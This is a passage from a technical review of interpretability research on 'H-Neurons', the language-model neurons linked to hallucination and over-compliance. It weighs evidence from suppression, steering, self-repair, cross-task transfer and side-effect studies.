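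The researchers also compared each neuron's weights before and after fine-tuning. For the weights that feed into a neuron and for those that carry its output, they calculated

change = 1 − cos(weights before, weights after)

where the cosine is 1 if the two sets of weights point in exactly the same direction. After putting both changes on a common scale and averaging them, they ranked all neurons from most changed (0) to least changed (1). A random group of neurons would have an average rank of about 0.5. The H-Neurons in Mistral Small averaged about 0.97, so fine-tuning had left them almost untouched compared with other neurons. In the Gemma and Llama models the average was above 0.58. That difference from chance is statistically reliable, but at the lower end it is not large.

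The comparison did not include the gate, a third set of weights that helps determine when each neuron in these models is active. Fine-tuning can also change a neuron's role without changing its own weights, by changing the earlier layers that drive it or the later layers that use its output. The base-model experiment tested only prediction, since Gao and colleagues ran the scaling tests on the assistants. There is therefore good evidence that the neurons already carried information about upcoming errors after pretraining, but weaker evidence that they already promoted compliance.

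Gao and colleagues trace the neurons to the pretraining objective, which rewards a model for predicting the next token whether or not the resulting statement is true. To continue a text fluently, the model must often guess. If this explanation is right, the neurons that support guessing developed through ordinary text prediction, so they are more likely to also serve purposes a developer would want to keep.

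### What the experiments did not measure

None of the four scaling tests measures how often the model gives false answers to factual questions, though the hope of reducing such answers is what makes switching off H-Neurons attractive. Vankadaru and colleagues make the same point, noting that the strongest causal result in the original work concerns over-compliance. The false-premise test comes closest, but correcting a false premise is a different task from recalling a fact.

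Studies that did measure factual accuracy found different results. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* used a citation-specific search to choose neurons for particular parts of a reference. Suppressing those neurons raised the accuracy of titles by 6.5 percentage points and of authors by 6.2, while removing random neurons made every part less accurate. Cavus and colleagues saw accuracy on trivia fall slightly when they suppressed their H-Neurons, and Vankadaru and colleagues found no reliable improvement on medical questions from steering.

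Gao and colleagues did look at factual performance at an earlier stage, when choosing the strength of the L1 penalty. A weak penalty lets in more neurons, including some that the model needs for general language use, and a strong one may leave out neurons that matter for hallucination. The researchers tried several strengths and chose the one with the highest value of

detection accuracy + TriviaQA performance with the selected neurons suppressed

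This is a sensible way to avoid obvious damage, but TriviaQA can no longer serve as an independent test of side effects, because the researchers had already favoured sets of neurons whose removal left TriviaQA performance high. A search without this criterion might select neurons whose suppression does more harm. The sum also allows a gain in one score to offset a loss in the other. In a hypothetical case, a setting with 78% detection accuracy and 60% on TriviaQA would beat one with 74% and 63%, despite the greater loss of factual performance.

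The four tests also do not measure general ability. The pushback test uses questions from MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and from sets of mathematics problems to see whether the model abandons a correct answer. Questions that the model got wrong at the start don't count, so the compliance rate would not show that suppression had made it worse at mathematics. The tests do not cover writing quality, coding or long conversations. The replication by Cavus and colleagues did not measure general abilities either, and they describe checking these after suppression as the most important next step for anyone who wants to use such interventions.

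Gao and colleagues think the neurons could be used directly to detect hallucinations, including flagging which words in a long response are likely to be false. They judged that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons was not enough to reduce hallucination, even though they had chosen the neurons partly because removing them did little harm on TriviaQA.

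## Why removing the identified neurons may change little

A neuron's activity can predict false answers without helping to cause them. Even a neuron that does help cause them may be one of hundreds that each contribute a little, so switching off the selected neurons won't do much unless together they account for a large share of the effect.

Galeone and colleagues' probe separated real places from invented ones perfectly, but when they zeroed the 500 neurons in layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B that best told the two apart, the model's behaviour did not change. One reason may be that many directions in a model can serve equally well for detection. The researchers built two near-perfect detectors by different methods, and the detectors' directions were about 83 degrees apart, which is nearly perpendicular. Neither lined up with the direction that makes the model refuse (the cosines were 0.12 and −0.06,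 where 1 would mean the same direction).

A direction that detects a behaviour can sometimes also control it. When the same model wrote JSON, it wrapped the output in code-fence marks every time. One direction predicted the marks, and adding it to the activations removed them in every test.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found a similar case among individual neurons when they asked four open models whether statements were true or false. One neuron in Llama 3 8B, and two in each of the other models, accounted for 53 to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers first noticed these neurons because they separated true from false statements most sharply, so a search for predictive neurons can find ones with a strong causal effect. But the researchers confirmed the neurons' role by changing their activations, and H-Neurons have done much less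 well on that kind of test.

### One neuron from a group

The search for H-Neurons tends to pick one neuron from a group that all carry similar information. Suppose two neurons have identical scores on every example and their weights must add up to 2. An L1 penalty adds the absolute weights, so it is the same whether one neuron gets all the weight (|2| + |0| = 2) or they share it equally (|1| + |1| = 2), and nothing favours keeping both. An L2 penalty adds the squared weights, so it is smaller when they share the weight (1² + 1² = 2) than when one gets it all (2² + 0² = 4), and both neurons stay. Real neurons are never exactly identical, and the L1 classifier tends to keep whichever fits the sample slightly better. If both push the model towards a false answer, zeroing only the selected neuron leaves the other's effect in place.

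Cavus and colleagues looked for signs of this in Gemma 3 4B.

| Questions | Neurons selected | With a close partner outside the list | Overlap between repeated searches | Also top-ranked under L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| Biomedical | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Search engine | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

A close partner is a neuron whose scores have a correlation stronger than 0.7, positive or negative, with those of the selected neuron. Nineteen of the 22 selected neurons had one. To measure overlap, the researchers repeated the search five times on resampled data, then divided the number of neurons that two lists shared by the number of distinct neurons in both. For two lists of ten, 0.47 means about six in common. (The trivia list comes from a repeat run, which selected ten neurons instead of nine.)

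Cavus and colleagues give no comparable figure for randomly chosen neurons. If most neurons in the model have a partner this close, the pattern isn't specific to hallucination, but the consequence for suppression is the same.

### What suppression did to accuracy

Suppressing the H-Neurons made both of the models that Cavus and colleagues tested slightly less accurate. On 500 trivia questions, Gemma gave about 12 fewer correct answers (236 instead of 248). Removing random neurons led to about seven fewer, so the choice of neurons accounted for about five questions. The researchers report a significant effect (p < 0.001), but their test compares the suppressed model with the unmodified one, so it doesn't show that H-Neurons differ from random neurons.

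The second model was MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Gemma, tested on biomedical questions. Suppressing the H-Neurons lowered its accuracy from 48.6% to 47.7%, while removing random neurons raised it to 50.4%, a larger change. Doubling the H-Neurons' activity also lowered accuracy in both models, so there is no sign that either suppressing or amplifying these neurons makes answers more accurate.

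Refusals were scored as wrong, so some of the fall in accuracy may come from the model declining more questions. On trivia, the number of responses not scored as correct rose from 252 to 264. Suppose the unmodified model never declined, so that all 252 were false answers. If the suppressed model declined 40 questions, it gave only 224 false answers, and an operator might accept the loss of 12 correct ones. If it declined none, it gave 264 false answers, and suppression made hallucination worse. Without refusal counts, the accuracy figures fit both possibilities.

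The best evidence for suppression comes from a search that guards against arbitrary selection. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* combined the L1 and L2 penalties, ran the classifier on 20 random halves of the data, and kept only neurons selected more than 60% of the time. This left 30 to 224 neurons for each part of a reference. Zeroing the title and author neurons produced the gains of a little over 6 points in those parts.

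The other parts did not respond as well. Zeroing the venue neurons lowered venue accuracy from 41.2% to 35.1%, and zeroing the year neurons lowered year accuracy from 48.5% to 46.5%. Zeroing the author neurons had a side effect on titles, whose accuracy fell from 76.3% to 69.1%.

Each condition involved only about 100 references, so the gain in title accuracy amounts to six or seven references. Removing random neurons lowered title accuracy to 59.9%, a surprisingly large effect for at most a few hundred neurons out of 1.77 million, which suggests that scores on a sample this small vary a lot. Across the five parts of a reference, removing the selected neurons gave better results than removing random ones, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.062).

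### A signal spread across the layer

Vankadaru and colleagues tested how many neurons a detector needs, using four open models, three of them medical, and four sets of medical questions. Their probes reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86 with the best layer of each model. They then compared probes using the *k* most predictive neurons in the layer with probes using *k* random ones.

The most predictive neurons outperformed random neurons mainly when *k* was below about 50. At about 300 of the layer's 11,008 or 14,336 neurons, random neurons did about as well. In all four models, 500 random neurons did better than the whole layer, probably because a probe with thousands of inputs fits noise in its training data. An L1 classifier kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons from a single layer. That number depends on the strength of the penalty, but it is far more than the nine that Cavus and colleagues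 found in a whole model.

The most predictive neurons also change from one token to the next. The top 50 at the end of the prompt and the top 50 at the first generated token had at most about three neurons in common, although the overall pattern of activity was similar at both positions. Zeroing a fixed list of neurons might therefore remove part of the signal at one token and miss most of it at the next.

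These AUROCs are probably less impressive than they look, because they pool all four sets of questions, and hallucination rates differ widely between the sets. Meditron, one of the medical models, gave wrong answers to 74% of the questions from medical board exams but to only 5% of those in an automatically generated set. Based on the published counts, a classifier that recognised only which set a question came from would reach an AUROC of about 0.77 for Meditron, compared with 0.80 for the actual probe. For PMC-LLaMA, another medical model, the corresponding figures are 0.76 and 0.77.

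A few hundred random neurons may well be enough to identify the set, which could partly explain why they did so well. The evidence for a widely spread error signal is stronger in Llama-3.1-8B, the general-purpose model. For that model, recognising the set would score only 0.67, compared with the probe's 0.86. Its probes also worked within each set, with AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.97.

Vankadaru and colleagues then tried to change the answers by steering activations at the layer where detection worked best. They targeted the most predictive neurons, the main direction of variation in the activations, and the average difference between hallucinated and correct answers, and used random neurons and unrelated directions as controls. On their measure, the output changed by 0.012 with the selected neurons and 0.008 with random ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.0002 to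 0.0096, which includes zero. Stronger steering did not make correct answers more likely. After correction for multiple comparisons, targeted steering had no significant advantage in any of the 16 pairs of model and question set.

Some of these tests could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers steered on only a fifth of the questions, which for Llama leaves about 18 wrong answers in the automatically generated set, so a method that corrected one in ten would fix about two. They also changed only one layer and kept the answers short. If they calculated the steering directions from all four sets together, those directions would partly separate one type of question from another, and there would be little reason to expect steering along them to correct an answer.

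### Compensation by later layers

Even a part of a model that strongly supports an answer can look unimportant when researchers remove it, because later layers may compensate for the loss. This is called self-repair. Researchers measure it using logits, the scores a model gives possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport an athlete plays. They replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt and measured how far the logit of the model's preferred token fell (the total effect). They compared this with how far it would have fallen if the outputs of all later layers had stayed the same (the direct effect). When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, the later layers'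 response reversed about 70% of the drop.

Part of the repair came from later attention layers that contributed more than usual. The rest came from late feed-forward blocks that normally suppress the leading token but did so less once its support had weakened. The model was trained without randomly switching off parts of the network, a technique that could have taught it to cope with damage.

Removing a whole layer is a much bigger change than removing a few neurons. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, and tested several families of models on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many later layers, but it was irregular, and for the same head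 it could be small on one token and larger than the head's own contribution on another.

Perhaps 30% of this repair happens without any other component changing its output. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its length. Removing a head tends to reduce that length, so the division leaves the other components' contributions slightly larger. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, of which the head supplies 0.5, and removing the head increases the rest by 2%. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.5.

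The components that compensate may also be hard to find in advance. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. Three attention heads normally help produce that name, but removing them reduced its lead over the wrong name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads took over. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the heads' individual effects added together.

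The best score based on the unmodified model identified the backup heads with an AUROC of 0.665. Comparing each head's effect before and after removing the first three heads raised the AUROC to 0.941. The search for H-Neurons uses only the unmodified model, so it could miss neurons that start to matter after suppression.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that "repair" is a misleading name, because the compensating parts were active all along. In their true/false task, they found later neurons and directions whose contribution to the verdict was roughly

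*b* + γλ

where *b* and γ are fixed for each unit and λ is the strength of the signal from the main neurons (1 normally, 0 when the signal is gone). If *b* is 0 and γ is −0.3, the unit subtracts 0.3 from the verdict in the unmodified model and nothing once the signal is gone. Removing a signal that contributed 1.0 directly would then cost only 0.7 overall, although nothing new has switched on. Of the 81 later units they tested, 68 followed such a line, and 52 of those worked against the main neurons. The proportion may be different elsewhere, since the researchers chose units with a visible link to words about truth and falsehood.

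Their analysis also measures how far zero ablation takes a neuron outside its usual range. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 before false answers and 4 before correct ones. Setting it to 5 every time removes the difference. Setting it to 0 does too, but puts it five times as far from the midpoint as either usual value.

None of these self-repair experiments removed H-Neurons, so the amount of compensation that follows their suppression is unknown.

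### An example with twenty neurons

A small calculation shows how duplication and compensation could combine. Suppose a model can either answer a question or decline it, and 20 correlated neurons each add 0.1 to the logit for answering. The total is 2, so the probability of answering is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88.

The classifier selects two of the 20 neurons. Zeroing them lowers the logit from 2.0 to 1.8 and the probability from 0.88 to 0.86. If later layers then restore half of that drop in the logit, it returns to 1.9 and the probability to 0.87. On 1,000 questions that the model should decline, it would give about 870 invented answers instead of 881. The two neurons could still be excellent predictors of invented answers, because their activity rises and falls with that of the other 18.

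Amplifying the same neurons would have a larger effect. Tripling their activity adds 0.4 to the logit and, before any compensation, raises the probability to 0.92, while zeroing them can subtract at most 0.2 from the logit.

### Why compliance changed but accuracy did not

Gao and colleagues found that amplifying H-Neurons generally made models more compliant, but *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* found that scaling them had no effect on factual errors. The latter study scaled H-Neurons and random neurons by factors from 0 to 3 in three models, using 200 questions from each of six subjects. Zeroing the H-Neurons raised the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316), or about seven answers in 3,600. Tripling their activity lowered the rate by 0.06 points, and scaling the random neurons had almost no effect.

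Some of the disagreement may come from how the researchers chose the neurons. They labelled each question from a single answer, whereas Gao and colleagues required ten consistent answers. When the researchers repeated the selection with different random seeds, the average overlap between the lists of neurons was only 0.467.

The tests also differed in the responses they allowed. In the compliance tests, a model could correct a false premise, stand by its answer or refuse a request. In five of the six subjects used for the null result, it had to choose from a fixed set of answers. A neuron that affects whether a model answers or declines can't change its score much when the model has to answer.

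The other two experiments have similar limits. Vankadaru and colleagues relied heavily on exam questions and measured whether answers were correct, and Cavus and colleagues scored refusals as wrong. So in all three experiments, a model would not have scored better by abstaining instead of giving a false answer.

The results are therefore compatible if H-Neurons have a small influence on whether a model goes along with a question and little or no influence on whether it recalls the right answer. A better test would use open questions, count abstentions separately and include random neurons as a control.

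### Removing more at once

Roy and colleagues note that their steering may have failed because it was too narrow, in which case a broader intervention could work better, or because the direction they used accompanies hallucination without causing it. In the example with twenty neurons, zeroing all of them would lower the probability of answering from 0.88 to 0.5, or to 0.73 if later layers compensated for half of the loss.

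Researchers could widen the intervention by looking for backups after each removal. They would suppress the H-Neurons, measure which other parts of the model had become more important, and suppress those too. Gong and colleagues' method measures this for attention heads, and it also helped complete circuits in eight models other than GPT-2. Applying it to hallucination would require a reliable way to score the answers in each round, and every round would remove more of the model.

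Researchers can also change several directions together, which is called intervening on a subspace. This could suit a signal that is spread over many neurons but follows a few shared patterns. Vankadaru and colleagues found a single direction that accounted for 48 to 77% of the variance in the activations and gave AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.79 by itself. They steered along this direction, among others, without success, so finding a compact signal does not guarantee that intervening on it will work.

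*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of the step-by-step reasoning that models write out, gives some evidence that steering along more directions has a larger effect. Steering along one direction changed the behaviour in at most 5% of one type of example, while a strong intervention on eight directions changed it in 14 of 57 (24.6%). With so few examples, the true rate could be from 15 to 37%. Steering had almost no effect on another type of example.

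A broader intervention may also remove information the model needs. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that steering did not correct errors in medical models, but erasing the information that predicted those errors lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points. The models apparently used that information to do the task.

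## Whether a fix found on one kind of question works on others

People ask a deployed model many kinds of questions, but researchers usually use a single benchmark, such as TriviaQA, to choose which neurons to suppress. Suppose a fifth of a model's hallucinations occur on questions like those in the benchmark, and suppression removes 30% of them. The total number of hallucinations falls by 6% if suppression has no effect on other questions, but rises by 2% if it makes hallucinations on those questions 10% more common.

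A detector transfers if the activity of the chosen neurons also predicts errors on new kinds of question, and an intervention transfers if suppressing those neurons also reduces errors there. Nearly all the evidence on transfer is about detectors.

### Transfer between six subjects

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* reports the broadest test of H-Neurons, on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained a separate classifier on each of six tasks and tested each classifier on all six. The general task was trivia with free-form answers, the legal task was picking the correct holding of a court case from five options, and the science task was multiple-choice school questions. The other three tasks were labelling the sentiment of financial sentences, judging whether an action was wrong, and deciding whether code had a security flaw.

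The table gives the AUROC for each combination, averaged over the five models.

| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
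| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

The classifiers averaged 0.783 on their own task and 0.563 on the others. The gap ranged from 0.160 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.294 in Phi-3.5-mini.

Legal and science questions are the main exception. In Mistral-7B, the legal classifier reached 0.873 on science and the science classifier 0.845 on law. The researchers suggest that both subjects rely on structured logical reasoning. A simpler explanation is that these were the only two multiple-choice exams, so the classifiers may have picked up something about choosing between options. A shared format isn't always enough, though. The moral and code tasks both require a choice between two labels, and transfer between them was close to chance. (The code classifiers barely worked on code itself.)

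Three of the six tasks are classification tasks, where a wrong label is not a hallucination in the usual sense. A model that labels a neutral sentence about a company's profits "positive" has misjudged the sentence but has not invented a fact. Poor transfer to these tasks may therefore show only that different kinds of error have different signs. But transfer was also poor between trivia and school science (0.604 in one direction and 0.559 in the other), which both mostly test factual knowledge.

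### Scores below chance

Some classifiers did worse than guessing on a new task. In Nemotron-Mini-4B, the classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgement, meaning it rated the correct answer as more likely to be wrong than the incorrect one in 79% of pairs. Neurons that indicated an error in one task indicated a correct answer in the other. The researchers warn that suppressing such neurons could increase errors on other tasks.

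This example is weaker than it looks. The classifier scored only 0.563 on code, and the same transfer gave scores between 0.488 and 0.662 in the other four models. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the 0.210, even though the moral test had only 66 items and this was the lowest of 150 transfer scores. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a random classifier would usually score between 0.36 and 0.64 on a test of that size.

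The evidence for a reversal is firmer in Phi-3.5-mini, whose legal classifier scored 0.256 on 192 moral items. The same transfer scored 0.779 in Nemotron and 0.747 in Qwen2.5-3B, so the reversal seems to depend on the model and doesn't show that law and morality have opposite error signals in general.

A neuron's correlation with errors can also reverse between tasks even if no neuron contributes to hallucination. Suppose a neuron is active whenever the model is about to answer "yes". If the model's "yes" answers are mostly wrong on code and mostly right on moral questions, the neuron's activity will predict errors in the first task and correct answers in the second.

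Other individual scores are uncertain too. Llama's moral test had only 26 items, so a random classifier could score anywhere from about 0.27 to 0.73. Llama's financial classifier scored 0.890 in the main results but 0.662 in the researchers' robustness check. The gap between 0.783 and 0.563 is more reliable than any single score because it averages many scores and appears in all five models.

### Transfer among factual questions

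Cavus and colleagues found better transfer when they used only open factual questions. They trained classifiers on Gemma 3 4B using trivia, biomedical or search-engine questions, and tested each on all three sets. The table shows the AUROC, with balanced accuracy in brackets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hallucinated answers the classifier flags and the share of correct answers it doesn't flag, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

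| Trained on | Trivia | Biomedical | Search engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.811 (0.712) | 0.868 (0.781) | 0.721 (0.653) |
| Biomedical | 0.626 (0.502) | 0.969 (0.913) | 0.646 (0.500) |
| Search engine | 0.684 (0.622) | 0.809 (0.540) | 0.702 (0.676) |

AUROC was above chance in all six transfers, and the classifier trained on trivia did better on biomedical questions than on trivia. But balanced accuracy was close to 0.5 in three of the six. In those three, the classifier still ranked hallucinated answers somewhat higher than correct ones, but its cut-off no longer separated them well. An operator who wanted to intervene only on flagged answers would need labelled examples of each new kind of question to reset the cut-off.

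The lists of neurons overlapped less than these results might suggest. The trivia and biomedical lists shared four neurons, the trivia and search-engine lists shared one, and the biomedical and search-engine lists shared none. Four is still far more than random selection from 348,160 neurons would produce. A classifier can transfer without shared neurons because the search may pick a different neuron from the same correlated group for each set of questions. Someone choosing neurons to switch off would therefore get a mostly different list depending on the benchmark.

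Vankadaru and colleagues tested only medical questions and still found uneven transfer. Two of their question sets come from medical exams and the other two from PubMedQA, which asks yes/no/maybe questions about research papers. The averages below are across all four models.

| Trained on | Tested on | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| An exam set | The same set | 0.68 |
| An exam set | The other exam set | 0.61 |
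| An exam set | A PubMedQA set | 0.59 |
| A PubMedQA set | The same set | 0.86 |
| A PubMedQA set | The other PubMedQA set | 0.72 |
| A PubMedQA set | An exam set | 0.52 |

Scores for individual transfers ranged from 0.413 to 0.903. Llama-3.1-8B did much better than the medical models on exams, scoring 0.762 and 0.821 when classifiers were transferred between the two exam sets. In Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, exam classifiers barely worked on the set they were trained on, so there was little to transfer.

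Together, these results suggest that transfer depends more on the form of a question than on its subject. Cavus and colleagues used open questions for both trivia and biomedicine, and the trivia classifier transferred well. Classifiers trained on PubMedQA were almost useless on the medical exams, which cover the same subject in a different format. A difference in format would also explain the poor transfer between free-form trivia and multiple-choice science.

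The pattern is tentative because the good results among open questions come from a single small model. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports less success with detectors trained on two of three question-answering sets and tested on the third. Neither a standard probe nor the paper's improved version transferred robustly.

### Detectors outside their training data

Detectors that use a model's whole internal state, instead of a few neurons, have similar problems. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined detectors on RAGTruth, a benchmark of three tasks based on supplied material: answering questions, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data. Llama-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of the business descriptions, compared with 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries.

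A rule that flags every business description and nothing else reaches an AUROC of 0.71. ReDeEP, a leading detector, scored 0.73 to 0.75. On the business descriptions alone, one version of ReDeEP scored 0.395, so most of its apparent success came from differences between the tasks. Detectors developed on RAGTruth scored between 0.48 and 0.55 overall when the researchers tested them on questions about Wikipedia passages.

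Pooling tasks doesn't always inflate results this much. On the same benchmark, *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports a probe score of 0.894 with all tasks pooled and 0.859 when averaged by task.

Detection can generalise better when it relies on how a model behaves over a conversation. In *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on one of six datasets, which included trivia, mathematics and reading comprehension, and tested them on the other five. Ordinary trained probes averaged 0.52 to 0.58 across four models. Some methods that needed no training scored higher, up to 0.70.

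The researchers' own method, SpikeScore, averaged 0.75 to 0.79. It continues the conversation with follow-up questions until the model has given 20 answers, and a probe scores each one. For any three consecutive scores s₁, s₂ and s₃, it calculates

|s₃ − 2s₂ + s₁|

and keeps the largest value. Scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 give 1.3, while a steady rise from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.4 gives 0. Conversations that began with a hallucination had sharper spikes on average, probably because the model contradicted itself more. The method requires 19 extra replies to check one answer, and it doesn't identify any neurons to suppress.

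### Step-by-step reasoning, long answers and other languages

Asking a model to reason step by step changes which neurons predict its errors. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, the average AUROC within a task was slightly higher with step-by-step prompts than with direct answers (0.806 compared with 0.783), but the effect varied widely. On trivia, it rose from 0.824 to 0.995 in Mistral and fell from 0.805 to 0.698 in Llama. The number of neurons selected for trivia rose from 71 to 171 in Phi-3.5-mini and fell from 131 to 55 in Nemotron. The researchers selected new neurons for each type of prompt, so these results don't show whether neurons chosen on direct answers would still work when the model reasons first.

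Long answers add another difficulty, because most of an answer may be correct. In one example from Dubanowska and colleagues, a model described an Indian restaurant at length and mentioned free WiFi, although the restaurant had none according to the data. A useful intervention would have to change that detail and leave the rest alone. Most of the neuron experiments used short answers, which Vankadaru and colleagues list as a limitation of their work.

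Transfer between languages depends heavily on the model. Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, trained detectors on English answers to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and applied them to Arabic answers. For Phi-4-mini, the English detector scored 0.780 on Arabic, about the same as one trained on Arabic (0.776). For SILMA-9B, a model optimised for Arabic, the English detector scored 0.433, far below the Arabic one (0.789). *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) also reports large drops when English-trained detectors are used on other languages. Training on several languages together largely removed these drops.

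### After further fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model again after release, which could make an old list of neurons out of date. Gao and colleagues' classifiers predicted errors in both the base models and the assistants, so some of the signal remains after fine-tuning. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that probes on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.951 before the model was tuned to follow instructions and 0.959 afterwards. However, they trained a new probe for the tuned model, so the result shows that the information was still there but not whether the old probe would have found it.

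Cavus and colleagues compared the neurons selected for Gemma on trivia with those selected for its medical version, MedGemma, on biomedical questions. Gemma's list had nine neurons and MedGemma's had seven, with three in both. This is an overlap of 0.23 on the measure they used for repeated searches, about half of what they got by repeating the trivia search on Gemma. Both the model and the questions changed, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from fine-tuning.

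Some interventions still work after a model is fine-tuned. Cavus and colleagues point out that the entity features Ferrando and colleagues studied came from base models but also affected the behaviour of chat models. An operator would still have to repeat the tests after each update.

### Transfer of the intervention itself

Poor transfer of a detector doesn't prove that suppression will fail. Suppose a neuron always pushes the model towards answering. On a new kind of question, it may be equally active before correct and wrong answers, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Switching it off would still make the model answer less often, but it would block correct answers as readily as wrong ones. If the AUROC is below 0.5 because the neuron is more active before correct answers, suppression will discourage correct answers more than wrong ones.

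*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* tests transfer directly by scaling the activity of neurons chosen on one task while the models worked on another. Switching the neurons off changed the error rate by 0.01 percentage points, and tripling their activity lowered it by 0.42 points, which could easily be chance. These results are weak evidence about transfer because suppression had no clear effect on the original task either. There was also no sign of the harm that the researchers feared from the below-chance scores.

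Lee and colleagues' work suggests why removing a direction might help on one dataset and do almost nothing on another. For each of three datasets, they calculated a direction as the average difference between the activations for hallucinated and factual answers. Removing a dataset's direction reduced hallucination detection on that dataset to chance. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the TruthfulQA direction also improved truthfulness on a multiple-choice version of that test.

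The directions from different datasets were nearly perpendicular, however, with a cosine of about 0.12. If two directions have a cosine of *c*, removing one leaves √(1 − c²) of the other's length, which is about 99.3% here.

Even within one dataset, the direction depended on where the answers came from. Lee and colleagues derived their directions from prepared answers, and one of these directions scored 0.477 when applied to answers Qwen had generated. Anyone using such a direction in a deployed model should therefore derive it from that model's own output.

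Gao and colleagues provide the best evidence that an intervention can transfer. They chose neurons using only trivia questions, and scaling those neurons affected behaviour on all four compliance tests, although the estimated effect of suppression was small. The result also shows that neurons chosen for one problem can affect behaviour that has little to do with it.

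## Damage to fluency and general ability

Suppressing a hallucination feature can damage unrelated output, such as summaries or code. Other features may overlap with the one the operator removes, and a single neuron may be active in several contexts. A strong change can also push activations outside the range that later layers were trained to process.

### Overlap between features

Suppose researchers have found a direction *d*, scaled to length 1, that represents hallucination. Projecting it out means replacing every activation vector *x* with

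x − (x · d)d

where x · d measures how far *x* extends along *d*. As in the earlier calculation for directions from different datasets, a feature whose direction has a cosine of *c* with *d* loses c² of its squared length, which is 1% for a cosine of 0.1 and 25% for a cosine of 0.5.

Removing one direction would take very little from most unrelated features. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have an average squared cosine of 1/4,096, so a randomly oriented feature would lose about 0.02% of its squared length on average. Features that point in a direction similar to the removed one would lose more, and these might include ones the model uses for estimating or writing fiction. Losses also add up as more directions are removed, and projecting out 200 random perpendicular directions would remove about 5% of the average feature's squared length (200/4,096).

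Adding a steering vector is riskier, because the side effect grows with the steering strength. Adding *s* × *d* also adds *s* × *c* along the other feature, even if that feature was absent. Suppose the stream vector has length 100 and the other feature normally contributes 5. Ferrando and colleagues steered at about twice the length of the stream vector, or 200 here. At a cosine of 0.1, that adds 20 along the other feature, four times its normal contribution.

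*FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a set of stress tests for steering, gives some support for this explanation. One of its case studies compared inference-time intervention with contrastive activation addition. The first, which Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2023 to elicit more truthful answers, shifts only selected components of the model. The second uses the usual kind of steering vector, an average difference in activations. The two methods reduced general ability by different amounts, which was consistent with how far each one overlapped with directions that matter for other tasks.

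### Activations outside the usual range

Later layers learn to process the activations that occur during training. *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes these activations as lying on or near a surface within the much larger activation space. A small steering shift may change the model's behaviour while keeping the activations near this surface, but a large one may move them so far away that later layers no longer process them reliably. The paper represents this with a validity factor between 0 and 1 that falls as steering gets stronger. The fall is an assumption, but it fits the measurements of steering strength described below.

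*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random steering vector in a realistically initialised model almost surely produces activations that do not occur naturally, and that this remains true after training. The theorem does not show that the output gets worse, since a tiny shift could leave the later layers' response almost unchanged.

Switching off a few neurons usually changes the activations much less than steering does, because it only removes what those neurons were adding. That probably limits the harm, but it also limits the benefit, as in the earlier example with twenty neurons. Switching off more neurons to get a larger benefit also moves the activations further from their usual range.

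### Whether neurons have unrelated jobs

Many neurons are active on seemingly unrelated inputs, which researchers call polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so some features must share. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Elhage and colleagues (2022), among others. On this account, features share a neuron because they rarely interfere with each other, and their meanings need not be related. A neuron that predicts invented dates might also help with French grammar, which a tester would have no particular reason to check.

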